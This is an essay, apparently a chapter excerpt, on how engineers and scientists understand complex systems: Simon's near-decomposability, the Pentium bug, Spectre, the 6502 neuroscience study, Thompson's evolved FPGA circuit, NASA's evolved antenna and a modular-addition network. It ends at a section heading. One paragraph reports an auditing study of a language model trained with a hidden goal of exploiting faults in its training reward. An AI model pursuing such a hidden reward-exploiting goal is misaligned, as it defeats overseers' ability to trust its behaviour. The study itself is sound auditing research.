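Dividing up knowledge works only if people can safely ignore most of what happens in other people's parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon explained when they can. He imagined a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between its rooms, and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles, which all start at different temperatures. After several hours, the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, but one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days, the whole building will be at the same temperature. Once temperatures have evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process.

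Simon called such a system nearly decomposable, meaning that its parts fall into groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. For the same temperature difference, heat flows quickly between neighbouring cubicles in the same room, slowly between cubicles separated by a room wall, and not at all directly between cubicles that do not touch. Over short periods, each group behaves almost as if the others did not exist, while over long periods the others affect it only through some total or average, such as the temperature of a room.

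Chip designers take care to build gates so that the rest of the circuit depends only on whether a gate's output counts as a 0 or a 1. The exact voltages still matter inside the gate, where they strongly affect one another. Each gate also restores a weakened voltage to its full value, so small disturbances do not build up along a chain of gates. The designer of an adder can therefore mostly ignore voltages.

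Simon also used a parable to explain why complicated things so often consist of parts within parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches from a thousand pieces each, and customers keep interrupting them with phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units, so an interruption never undoes more than a few pieces' worth of work. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of an interruption as each piece is added, Tempus finishes only about one in 23,000 of the watches he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus takes four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch, though an exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about two thousand.

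Simon used the parable to explain that nature has so many hierarchies because things with stable parts form faster. The parable gives little reason to expect a hierarchy in a trained network, because a training program adjusts all the weights together and an interruption does not undo the training already done. Simon also warned that important complex systems without a hierarchy, if they exist, may largely escape our understanding, because analysing them would require keeping track of too many interactions at once.

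### The Pentium division bug, Spectre and Meltdown

A programmer who relies on a wrong description of a chip can get wrong results. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, noticed that his Pentium computer gave the wrong answer for 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441, while older machines got it right. Intel, which made the Pentium, first dismissed the flaw as trivial but later spent $475 million replacing the chips.

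The Pentium produced the answer to a division in base four, one digit at a time. For each digit, a circuit looked up an entry in a table of 2,048, using the first few binary digits of the divisor and of the remainder so far. The table could be coarse because the method allows negative digits, which correct small errors. In decimal terms, someone dividing 870 by 30 might guess 3 for the first digit, overshoot by 30, and follow it with −1, which gives 30 − 1 = 29. The Pentium's digits ran from −2 to 2. In units of the current digit, all the later digits together could therefore add at most:

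2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3

Five entries in the table held 0 instead of 2, an error too large for the later digits to correct. Only about one random division in 9 billion used a bad entry, so a billion random tests would have had roughly a 90 per cent chance of missing the flaw.

Intel blamed a script that had left out some entries. Ken Shirriff, who studies old chips, read the whole table off the transistors under a microscope. In *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), he reported that 16 entries were missing, 11 of them harmlessly, and that the pattern fits a mathematical mistake better than a copying error. The fast adder that supplies the remainder sometimes makes it look slightly too small. Whoever calculated the edges of the table corrected for this at an edge where the correction did not belong. On this account, the engineers misjudged how one block affects its neighbour, a kind of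 mistake that Simon's scheme leaves room for.

Intel's repair illustrates why engineers can accept layouts that no person chose. A program called Espresso had packed the table into 112 rows of transistors. To fix the bug, Intel filled every unused entry with a 2. This made the table more regular, and the new pattern of transistors was about a third smaller and different throughout. As Shirriff points out, nobody can identify which transistors fixed the bug, but anyone who understands the table can explain why the new one is right.

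In January 2018 several groups of researchers announced two flaws of another kind, Spectre and Meltdown. Since the 1990s, fast processors have started work before knowing whether it is needed. If the next step depends on a test whose result has not arrived, such as whether a program may read a certain entry in a list, the processor predicts the result and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work, leaving the state defined by the instruction set as if the work had never been done.

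During work that the processor will later discard, a Spectre attacker can make it read a secret number between 0 and 255 and use that number to choose which of 256 places in memory to fetch. The processor discards the number, but the contents of the chosen place stay in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the secret number. Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel's processors, used the same kind of trace to read memory reserved for the operating system.

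Unlike the Pentium, the processors open to Spectre matched their description, but that description covered the results of instructions and left out how long they take. Two programs that share a cache affect each other's timing a little, and for most purposes a designer can ignore this, as Simon would expect. Attackers exploited this small effect by measuring it repeatedly. Specialists had known for years that timing can leak secrets, and chip architects understood prediction and caches, but because the knowledge was divided between them, it took more than twenty years for people to put it together. Once researchers had found the flaws, though, they could explain them exactly, and engineers could block many of the attacks with software changes that made computers somewhat slower.

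### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

Engineers understand chips well, so researchers can use one to test methods for studying things that nobody understands. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of brain research this way in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They drew on the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. He suspected that biologists would obtain many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them, and note which damage caused which fault.

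Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. Another team had already dissolved the packaging of several of these chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors. A simulation built from this wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second. The "behaviours" they studied were the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which ran without a player because the simulation was too slow for anyone to play.

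Neuroscientists have long studied what people and animals can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip by fixing each transistor in turn in the "on" position and checking whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) The transistors that stopped only one game do simple jobs, such as helping to add, that any program can use. That game needed them while starting up and the others did not, but a researcher who got the same result from a brain might conclude that some cells were specific to Donkey Kong.

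Another standard method is to find out which stimuli make a nerve cell fire. Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a firing, and found a few transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen. None of the five they displayed had any direct connection with brightness. The relationship probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture varied with the stage of the game.

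Jonas and Kording found hardly any correlation between pairs of transistors, but a sample of 64 showed far more joint activity than independent transistors would produce. Neuroscientists see the same combination in nerve cells and often hope to use it to learn how the cells interact. Average activity in different regions of the chip also had rhythms resembling brain waves, though these were only by-products of the computation.

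They then tested whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another, which neuroscientists often treat as a sign of influence. The resulting map was partly correct. It showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

Finally, they compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns that roughly reproduce it when added together in varying amounts. They compared these patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some closely followed the clock that times the chip's operations, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both findings are correct, but knowing that a chip has a clock and uses memory doesn't explain how it adds.

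The researchers already had all the data, so more would not have helped. They could predict every voltage by running the simulation, and with the right equipment somebody could have made a working copy. Their analyses did not supply the middle level of the explanation, which consists of the gates, adders, registers and decoder. A group of transistors counts as a register because of what it does for the rest of the chip, and neither its average activity nor the effect of breaking it shows what it does.

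The choice of behaviours made this worse. Donkey Kong is a program in memory, and no part of the processor is specific to it, so sorting transistors by game was bound to give a strange list. Jonas and Kording suggested that they would have learned more from the damage experiments if they had controlled which instructions the chip was carrying out. If it were only adding, the transistors that mattered would mostly be those involved in fetching instructions and adding.

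### Whether the methods or the hypotheses were at fault

Some neuroscientists thought the comparison unfair. When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience loved it and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. In the same article, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute pointed out that a chip can run any program, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". He added in Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* that a logic analyser, which reads digital signals, works very well on chips but would fail completely on a brain.

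Sejnowski is right that the methods were poorly suited to the chip, and his point about software largely explains why some transistors seemed specific to Donkey Kong. But neither point shows that the methods work on brains. To test that, researchers need a system that is more like a brain but that they can still inspect completely.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small neural network that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary program had produced it by trying many patterns of connections. It played poorly, but averaged 337 points against 148 for random moves. When the experimenters removed neuron 0, the score hardly changed. Cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Presumably, without that connection, the neuron sent misleading signals, which was worse than sending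 none.

To test the parts in combination, the experimenters then put them in a random order, removed them one after another, and recorded how much the score changed with each removal. A part's average change over 1,000 such orders estimates its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the members of a team. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important part. Removing each part on its own had missed this, so that method can mislead even in a neural network. The Shapley values only ranked the parts, however, and the experimenters had to examine the connections to learn what neuron 0 was doing.

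Others thought Jonas and Kording mainly lacked good hypotheses. Krauss and Schilling (2020), in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, argued that someone who suspected that the chip did arithmetic could have predicted that it contained one-bit adders, and then looked for them. Jonas and Kording had said much the same. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, described working upwards from a single transistor, varying its voltages until its behaviour is clear, then doing the same with a handful of transistors to discover the gates, and then with a small circuit such as an adder.

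The Pentium affair supports them. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed arithmetic circuits for other chips, worked out how the Pentium divides by studying a list of divisions it got wrong, without seeing inside it. The numbers in those divisions followed a pattern involving powers of two, which suggested that the chip worked in base four, and the extreme rarity of the errors suggested a particular kind of fast adder. He then wrote a simulation that made the same mistakes as the chip. Coe had far less data than Jonas and Kording, but he knew what dividers usually look like. Nobody has comparable experience of brains, and Benster admits that we do not know whether a brain has a hierarchy of modules.

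People who disagree about methods also need a way to tell when one has succeeded. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, took up Lazebnik's idea that whoever understands a thing can fix it. By their definition, people have reverse-engineered a system if they can use a short description of it to find the smallest set of changes that will make it behave in a specified new way. The description must be short so that nobody can pass by storing a complete simulation and trying every possible change. Jonas and Kording's damage experiments would fail this test because they show which transistor to break to stop Donkey Kong, but not how to make the chip subtract instead of add. Gurushankar and Grover proved that no single procedure can succeed for every possible system, but this does not rule out success with a particular one,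 and they worked through several small examples.

### Testing interpretability methods on known answers

People who study the insides of AI systems face a milder form of the neuroscientists' problem. They too have complete data and can change anything they like. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that they are repeating the mistake of the 6502 study by collecting correlations without a prior theory of what the parts do. This is too sweeping, because one of the methods Seol lists, activation patching, is an experiment in which researchers replace internal values and see how the output changes. Seol also says that if a small chip can't be interpreted even with complete data, a far larger network must be hopeless. But undergraduates learn how the 6502 works, so the study showed only that certain methods fail to explain it.

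However, analysis can find patterns that explain nothing. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (research that tries to work out what a network's internal parts compute), calls it a key challenge to distinguish explanations that match the network's real computation from stories that people impose on it. A simple precaution is to try a method on a network that has learned nothing, as researchers have done with sparse autoencoders, and see whether it still produces apparent findings.

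A more demanding test uses networks whose algorithm the researchers know. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind released Tracr, a tool that translates a short, human-written program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. These weights differ greatly from trained ones, so a method might do well on them and badly on real networks. *InterpBench* (2024) instead offers transformers trained in a way that forces them to use a chosen algorithm.

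Suppose the chosen algorithm adds two numbers and multiplies the sum by a third. Given 1, 2 and 5, it produces 15, and given 4, 3 and 2, it produces 14. If the network stores the sum in the intended place, copying the contents of that place from the second run into the first should change the answer from 15 to 7 × 5 = 35. Training rewards the network for correct answers both in ordinary runs and after such swaps, and penalises it if swaps in places that should not matter change the output. Researchers can then run a circuit-finding method on the network and count how many of the true parts it finds and how many wrong ones it adds.

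In 2025 Aaron Mueller and colleagues published a larger benchmark, which includes language models doing arithmetic and answering multiple-choice questions. One task was to locate a particular quantity inside the network. A method that learned from examples of that quantity did better than methods that first divided up the network's activity without such guidance. This fits what happened with the chip, where knowing that it contained adders would have helped a great deal.

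It also points to a weakness of tests with known answers. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, warned that researchers who know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own knowledge guided them to it. The answers in such tests are also algorithms that people thought of, and training may produce others. Lindsay therefore preferred to try methods on ordinary trained networks, use the resulting explanations to predict the outcome of a new experiment, and then run the experiment. Correctly revealing a mechanism nobody expected is a much harder test of a method than recovering a familiar one.

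In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic addressed part of this worry by keeping the answer secret. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known faults in the automatic scoring used during training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, it is hard to say how much studying the internals helped. Such studies are still far from routine. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes the field's standards as still evolving and finds it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

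## A circuit evolved on a chip that its maker could not explain

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a program to find a circuit by trial and error. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes the circuit, which distinguished a low tone from a high one with fewer parts than many people had thought possible. The designers of the 6502 could have told Jonas and Kording what every register was for, but nobody could have explained the parts of Thompson's circuit that way. After much effort, he and a colleague later worked out most of how it told the tones apart.

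### The task and the search

The circuit received an electrical signal that switched on and off either 1,000 times a second (1 kHz) or 10,000 times a second (10 kHz). Its output had to stay at 5 volts for one of these frequencies and at 0 for the other. An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock and have it count the ticks between one switch and the next. Thompson provided no clock or other timing parts. The circuit could use only a hundred logic cells, each of which responds to a change at its input within about five nanoseconds (billionths of a second), roughly 1/200,000 of one cycle of the 1 kHz signal.

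The cells were part of a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip that its user can rewire by loading a list of settings into its memory. Thompson's chip had 4,096 cells in a square grid, and he used a 10-by-10 corner. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours by a simple logical rule, pass signals straight across, or do both. Setting one cell took 18 binary digits, so a string of 1,800 noughts and ones, called the "genotype", described a whole circuit. There are about 10⁵⁴² such strings.

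Thompson searched for a circuit with an evolutionary algorithm, which is modelled on breeding. It keeps a population of candidates, scores each with a "fitness" measure, and makes the next generation from altered copies of the better ones. Thompson's program started with 50 random strings of binary digits, each describing a circuit. In each generation it kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones, choosing parents by rank so that the best string averaged twice as many offspring as one ranked in the middle. Seven times in ten it combined two parents by cutting both strings at the same place and joining the start of one to the end of the other, so 101100 and 010011 might produce 101011. It also flipped two or three random digits in a typical new string. Unlike gradient descent, the program made its changes at random and used the scores to choose which strings to copy.

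Thompson did not simulate the circuits. For each string, the program set up the real chip and fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while a separate device added up the output voltage during each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was:

fitness = | k₁ × total output during the 1 kHz bursts − k₂ × total output during the 10 kHz bursts |

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could use the high voltage for either tone. Thompson chose nearly equal values for k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. Without this correction, small quirks of measurement gave these useless circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson had to design the measure with some care. An earlier version, which recorded only whether the output counted as high or low, failed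 because it didn't reward small improvements.

The best circuit changed as follows:

| Generation | Output for the 1 kHz tone | Output for the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 volts | steady 5 volts |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | high, with occasional dips | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost steady 5 volts | roughly a copy of the input |
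| 1,400 | mostly high, but irregular | mostly low, but irregular |
| 2,800 | steady 0 volts | 5 volts, with rapid stray pulses |
| 3,500 | steady 0 volts | steady 5 volts |

Rare spikes remained in the output until about generation 4,100, and Thompson ended the run at generation 5,000. It took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on about 250,000 five-second tests, and he worked on another project in the meantime.

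Between generations 1,100 and 1,400, the search replaced a tidy partial solution with a messier one that allowed further progress. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Digital designers let feedback loops, in which a gate's output can affect its own input, operate only at set moments, so that every gate has time to settle at a clear 0 or 1. This rule lets them safely ignore the exact voltages. Thompson left it out because he wanted the search to be able to use anything the silicon could do.

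### Cells that mattered without a connection

Thompson first traced every path along which a signal could reach the output, which ruled out about half of the cells and wires. A program then picked cells at random, fixed the output of each at a constant 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked. When no more cells could be fixed without harm, 32 remained.

Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output. Holding the result of any one of those in the top left corner constant caused only slight damage, such as an occasional stray pulse. Doing the same to another cell, at the bottom right, badly disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used its result. Since the wiring gave these cells no way to affect the output, Thompson supposed that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields. Like Jonas and Kording's later damage experiments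 on the 6502, this experiment was much better at showing which parts mattered than at showing what they did.

The circuit also depended on temperature. During the run the chip's case was at about 31°C, give or take five degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Each change slightly shifted the frequencies at which the output switched, so one of the two tones no longer gave a completely steady output. His measurements show a milder effect than the one described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, which reports that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab.

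Thompson then loaded the circuit onto a different corner of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored full performance. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model. No two transistors are exactly alike. Digital design makes the differences harmless, but this circuit had come to rely on some of them. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that tolerated these differences would score well.

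### What Thompson and Layzell found

In a longer analysis published in 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell first treated the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates and drew the circuit as a logic diagram. The circuit was full of feedback loops, so they did not expect the diagram to capture everything. With some gates, one input can settle the output by itself. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 if either input is 0. The diagram showed that whenever the circuit's input signal was high, gates of this kind settled one another in a cascade, which broke every loop in two of the circuit's three parts, A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in A and B had fixed values, which they kept until the signal dropped. Part C, which supplies the output, contains a loop that can hold a steady value.

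Thompson and Layzell then found that the output changed only immediately after the input signal dropped from high to low. A single pulse was enough, without a continuous tone, and the output settled at the correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. A pulse lasts 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) for the lower tone and 50 microseconds for the higher one. The circuit was therefore responding to the length of the pulse, although its gates had apparently done nothing for nearly all the time the pulse lasted.

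They found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. A chip of this type uses more power when its gates switch, and during a pulse its power use fell to the resting level. They also routed internal signals, one at a time, to a pin where they could measure them. The extra wiring sometimes altered or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working. None showed any activity during a pulse. Very short pulses might still have been circulating unseen, so they designed a two-cell detector by hand, which found none.

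Thompson and Layzell tried twice to reproduce the circuit outside the FPGA, and failed both times. They first simulated it with many different delays and stray capacitances (places where a little charge can collect), but the simulation never distinguished the tones. They then built it from separate small chips, imitating the way the FPGA makes its gates and the relative delays between them, but this version didn't work either. The original circuit measured the length of the pulse using some property of the FPGA that neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit had.

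Thompson and Layzell found another clue in the history of the run, in the first circuit that had responded to frequency at all. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate ancestor had always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams because the mutations had changed only details such as where a cell took a signal it did not use. A description of the circuit's logic therefore does not show the decisive step in its evolution.

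They concluded that part A starts to oscillate when the pulse ends, in a way that depends on the pulse's length. Parts B and C turn the differences in the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady high or low output. This works only if the signals from A reach B and C with exactly the right delays. The puzzling unconnected cells all lie on or next to the paths of these signals, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells.

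Thompson and Layzell could not explain how the length of the pulse affects part A's starting state. They had ruled out activity in the gates, the chip heating itself, and gates hovering between 0 and 1. One guess was that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

### From "how does it work?" to "will it keep working?"

Thompson and Layzell thought that many people see the essence of understanding a system as being able to point to its parts and say what each does, and that this is not always possible with an evolved system. So instead of asking the general question of how the circuit worked, they asked narrower ones that an engineer would need answered before using it, most importantly whether it would keep working.

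A circuit with feedback loops can run normally for a long time and then suddenly start behaving differently, even if its surroundings stay the same. A search that tests each candidate for five seconds would not detect this. Longer tests would help only up to a point, and would slow the search greatly.

The analysis gave better evidence of long-term reliability than a longer test could have. Every high half-cycle forces all the gates into the same fixed state, so faults cannot build up in the loops over thousands of cycles. At 10 kHz, this reset happens 10,000 times a second. The argument resembles the proof that inserting numbers into place one by one sorts a list of any length. Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely, although they still did not fully know how the circuit worked.

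This reasoning has a weak point. The unexplained effect in part A must survive the reset, because otherwise the circuit could not respond to the pulse's length, so something on the chip does carry over from one moment to the next. However, the circuit classified single pulses correctly even with only 200 nanoseconds of low signal on either side, which suggests that it depends on little besides the latest pulse. The reset also does not protect the circuit from heat, whose effect Thompson measured, or from the ageing of the silicon.

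Lukáš Sekanina, a computer scientist at Brno University of Technology, argued in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem* (2005) that evolution can produce a system that meets its specification, but that in general we do not understand how or why it computes, and so cannot class it as a computing mechanism. The tone circuit only partly fits either this description or Flint's claim that search yields things people cannot divide into describable parts. Thompson and Layzell divided the circuit into three parts, could say what two of them do, and could predict how a change in temperature would shift its response. But to get a different circuit they had to run the search again, because they did not know which of the 1,800 digits to alter.

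### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Other researchers soon found the same dependence on the hardware. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, describes circuits evolved to switch on and off at a chosen frequency. The circuits were sensitive to temperature and to the particular piece of silicon they ran on. They also met the target in an unintended way, by running at a multiple of the chosen frequency that gave the same measurement as the frequency itself.

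Work of this kind then nearly stopped because Xilinx discontinued the chip Thompson had used, and manufacturers began to keep secret how the settings of their newer chips corresponded to the wiring. In 2015 two programmers presented a complete description of the settings of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. They had worked out the description for other purposes.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used this chip to evolve a circuit that had to produce a set number of pulses per second. They then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. On two of them it produced nothing, and on the third it ran at a very different rate, about 30,000 pulses a second. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the rate rose by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, though the circuit recovered when it cooled. Thompson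 had reported much less sensitivity in the tone circuit. Some variation between chips has nothing to do with evolution. A simple oscillator that Whitley and colleagues designed by hand ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 million cycles a second on four chips, but it worked on all of them.

A year later, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan did evolve a tone discriminator on the same modern chip, mapping the cells of the old Xilinx design onto it (*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, 2022). The task therefore does not require the discontinued chip. They could also load more than 130 times as many circuits per second as earlier attempts. A group of Cornell students recreated a 1990s experiment differently, by programming a modern FPGA to imitate the old Xilinx one (Hackaday, *Yo Dawg, I Heard You Like FPGAs*, 2019). This kind of imitation copies what the cells compute but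 not the electrical quirks of the original silicon, which Thompson's circuit needed.

Thompson's idea of making tolerance part of the test has also had some success. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), Garvie, Flascher, Thompson and colleagues evolved circuits of individual transistors that steered a small robot using a camera. In some runs they scored each candidate in several areas of the chip, and got circuits that worked in all of them. They also developed an analysis method that gave them some insight into how the circuits worked.

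### NASA's evolved antenna

NASA used an evolutionary algorithm to find an antenna design for Space Technology 5, a mission of three satellites, each about half a metre across, that studied the Earth's magnetosphere. The antenna is a single wire with several bends, like a misshapen paper clip. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that it was launched on 22 March 2006 and was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

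The antenna's requirements fitted on a page. It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit into a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. Between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The share of the power fed to it that could bounce back was also limited, to less than 1 per cent for the transmitter.

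The program evolved instructions for building the wire rather than the shape itself, such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated the radio waves that each finished shape would send out. The program then multiplied three penalties, for reflected power, for a weak average signal and for individual directions in which the signal was too weak, and looked for the design with the lowest product. The first design took about ten hours of computing, according to SpaceNews.

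That design had four identical arms and was already in flight tests when NASA changed the satellites' orbit. The antenna now also needed a reasonable signal closer to its axis. The engineers knew from the physics that the signals from four identical, symmetrically arranged arms must cancel out along the axis, so searching further among such shapes could not succeed. They switched to a single arm, ruled out branches because these had been hard to make precisely, and rewarded an even signal all the way round because the satellites would be spinning. The program still chose the bends, and within a month they had a new antenna.

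Linden and colleagues compared the evolved antenna with a conventional one that a contractor had designed for the mission. On a model of the satellite, two conventional antennas achieved 38 per cent efficiency, one of each kind achieved 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas achieved 93 per cent. The evolved antenna also took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one.

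### Radio chips with shapes that nobody drew

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University applies a similar method to chips that send and receive radio signals. Engineers have traditionally designed these chips by hand, adjusting circuits they know. The group instead starts from what the chip must do and works backwards to a layout, as Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) describes.

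The unusual parts of these chips are patterns of metal that guide, split or filter radio waves. Engineers often describe such a pattern as a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or empty. Even a 16 by 16 grid allows about 10⁷⁷ patterns, and accurately calculating how waves move through one is slow. The Princeton researchers and their collaborators in India therefore trained a neural network to predict a pattern's electrical behaviour quickly, and used an evolutionary algorithm to search among patterns, as *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* explains. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) applies the same combination to part of an efficient type of amplifier.

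The results look random. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Sengupta as saying, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." This is true in that nobody can say what a particular square of metal is for. Asking may be pointless, since the waves in each part of the pattern affect those in every other part, and the pattern has no groups of the kind that Simon described. But engineers know what the whole pattern must do and which laws govern it. They can check the winning pattern with a full calculation instead of relying on the neural network's prediction, then make the chip and measure it. These checks are necessary because, according to SciTechDaily, the method still produces faulty designs that people have to correct.

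Searching for new chip designs doesn't require a neural network. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a University of Southern California method that searches using only physics calculations. It can use several of a chip's metal layers, while the earlier Princeton work used one. There are too many possible designs for any set of training examples to cover.

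Engineers could accept such odd shapes because they could predict what a shape would do without knowing why it was a good one. The equations for radio waves have been known since the nineteenth century, and they apply to bent wires as well as straight ones. Thompson and Layzell could not predict their circuit's behavior in this way, because their simulation left out the effect the circuit relied on.

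Testing is also unusually informative for antennas and metal patterns because they are linear, meaning that their response to two signals together is the sum of their responses to each alone. Any radio signal is a sum of pure tones, so engineers who have measured a metal pattern's response to every frequency in a band know its response to every possible signal in that band, including ones that nobody has ever sent. For an antenna, they must also measure every direction.

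A neural network is not linear, so its outputs for two inputs do not determine its output for their sum. Replacing negative numbers with zero, as the neurons in the first section do, is enough to make it nonlinear. But researchers can examine a network without disturbing it, which Thompson and Layzell could not always do with their circuit. In several small networks, this has been enough to recover the algorithm that training found.

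## Small neural networks whose learned algorithm has been worked out

The best-known of these networks adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how it does this. Researchers still use this explanation as a standard example of what people can learn from a network's weights, although they have since disputed parts of it.

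### How the network adds

Mathematicians call this modular addition. A clock face works modulo 12. Four hours after 11 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 equals 37.

Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer with 512 neurons to add pairs of numbers. They used 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs for training and kept the rest for testing. They gave it the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

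The trained network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents this position by its coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). If k is 1, the numbers go once round the circle, like the hours on a clock. If k is 14, each number sits 14 places further round than the one before it. The network mainly uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

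It then combines the coordinates of a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The results are the coordinates of the sum. A sum that goes past a full turn comes round to the start again, so the network never has to divide. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

score of c = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

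A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens only when c is the correct remainder.

The steps are easier to follow modulo 5 with a single frequency, so that w = 2π/5, or 72 degrees. Take a = 3 and b = 4. Their angles are 216 and 288 degrees, and their coordinates are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The identities give:

cos(w × 7) = (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81

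sin(w × 7) = (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59

This is the point at 144 degrees, where the number 2 sits. The scores are:

| Candidate answer c | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 4 | −0.81 |

The highest score belongs to 2, which is the remainder of 7 after division by 5.

With a single circle, the correct answer modulo 113 would score only slightly higher than the closest wrong ones, 1 against 0.998. The network adds the scores from all its circles. Two numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on some of the others, so a wrong answer rarely scores high on all of them. If the five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.6.

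### Evidence that the network uses this method

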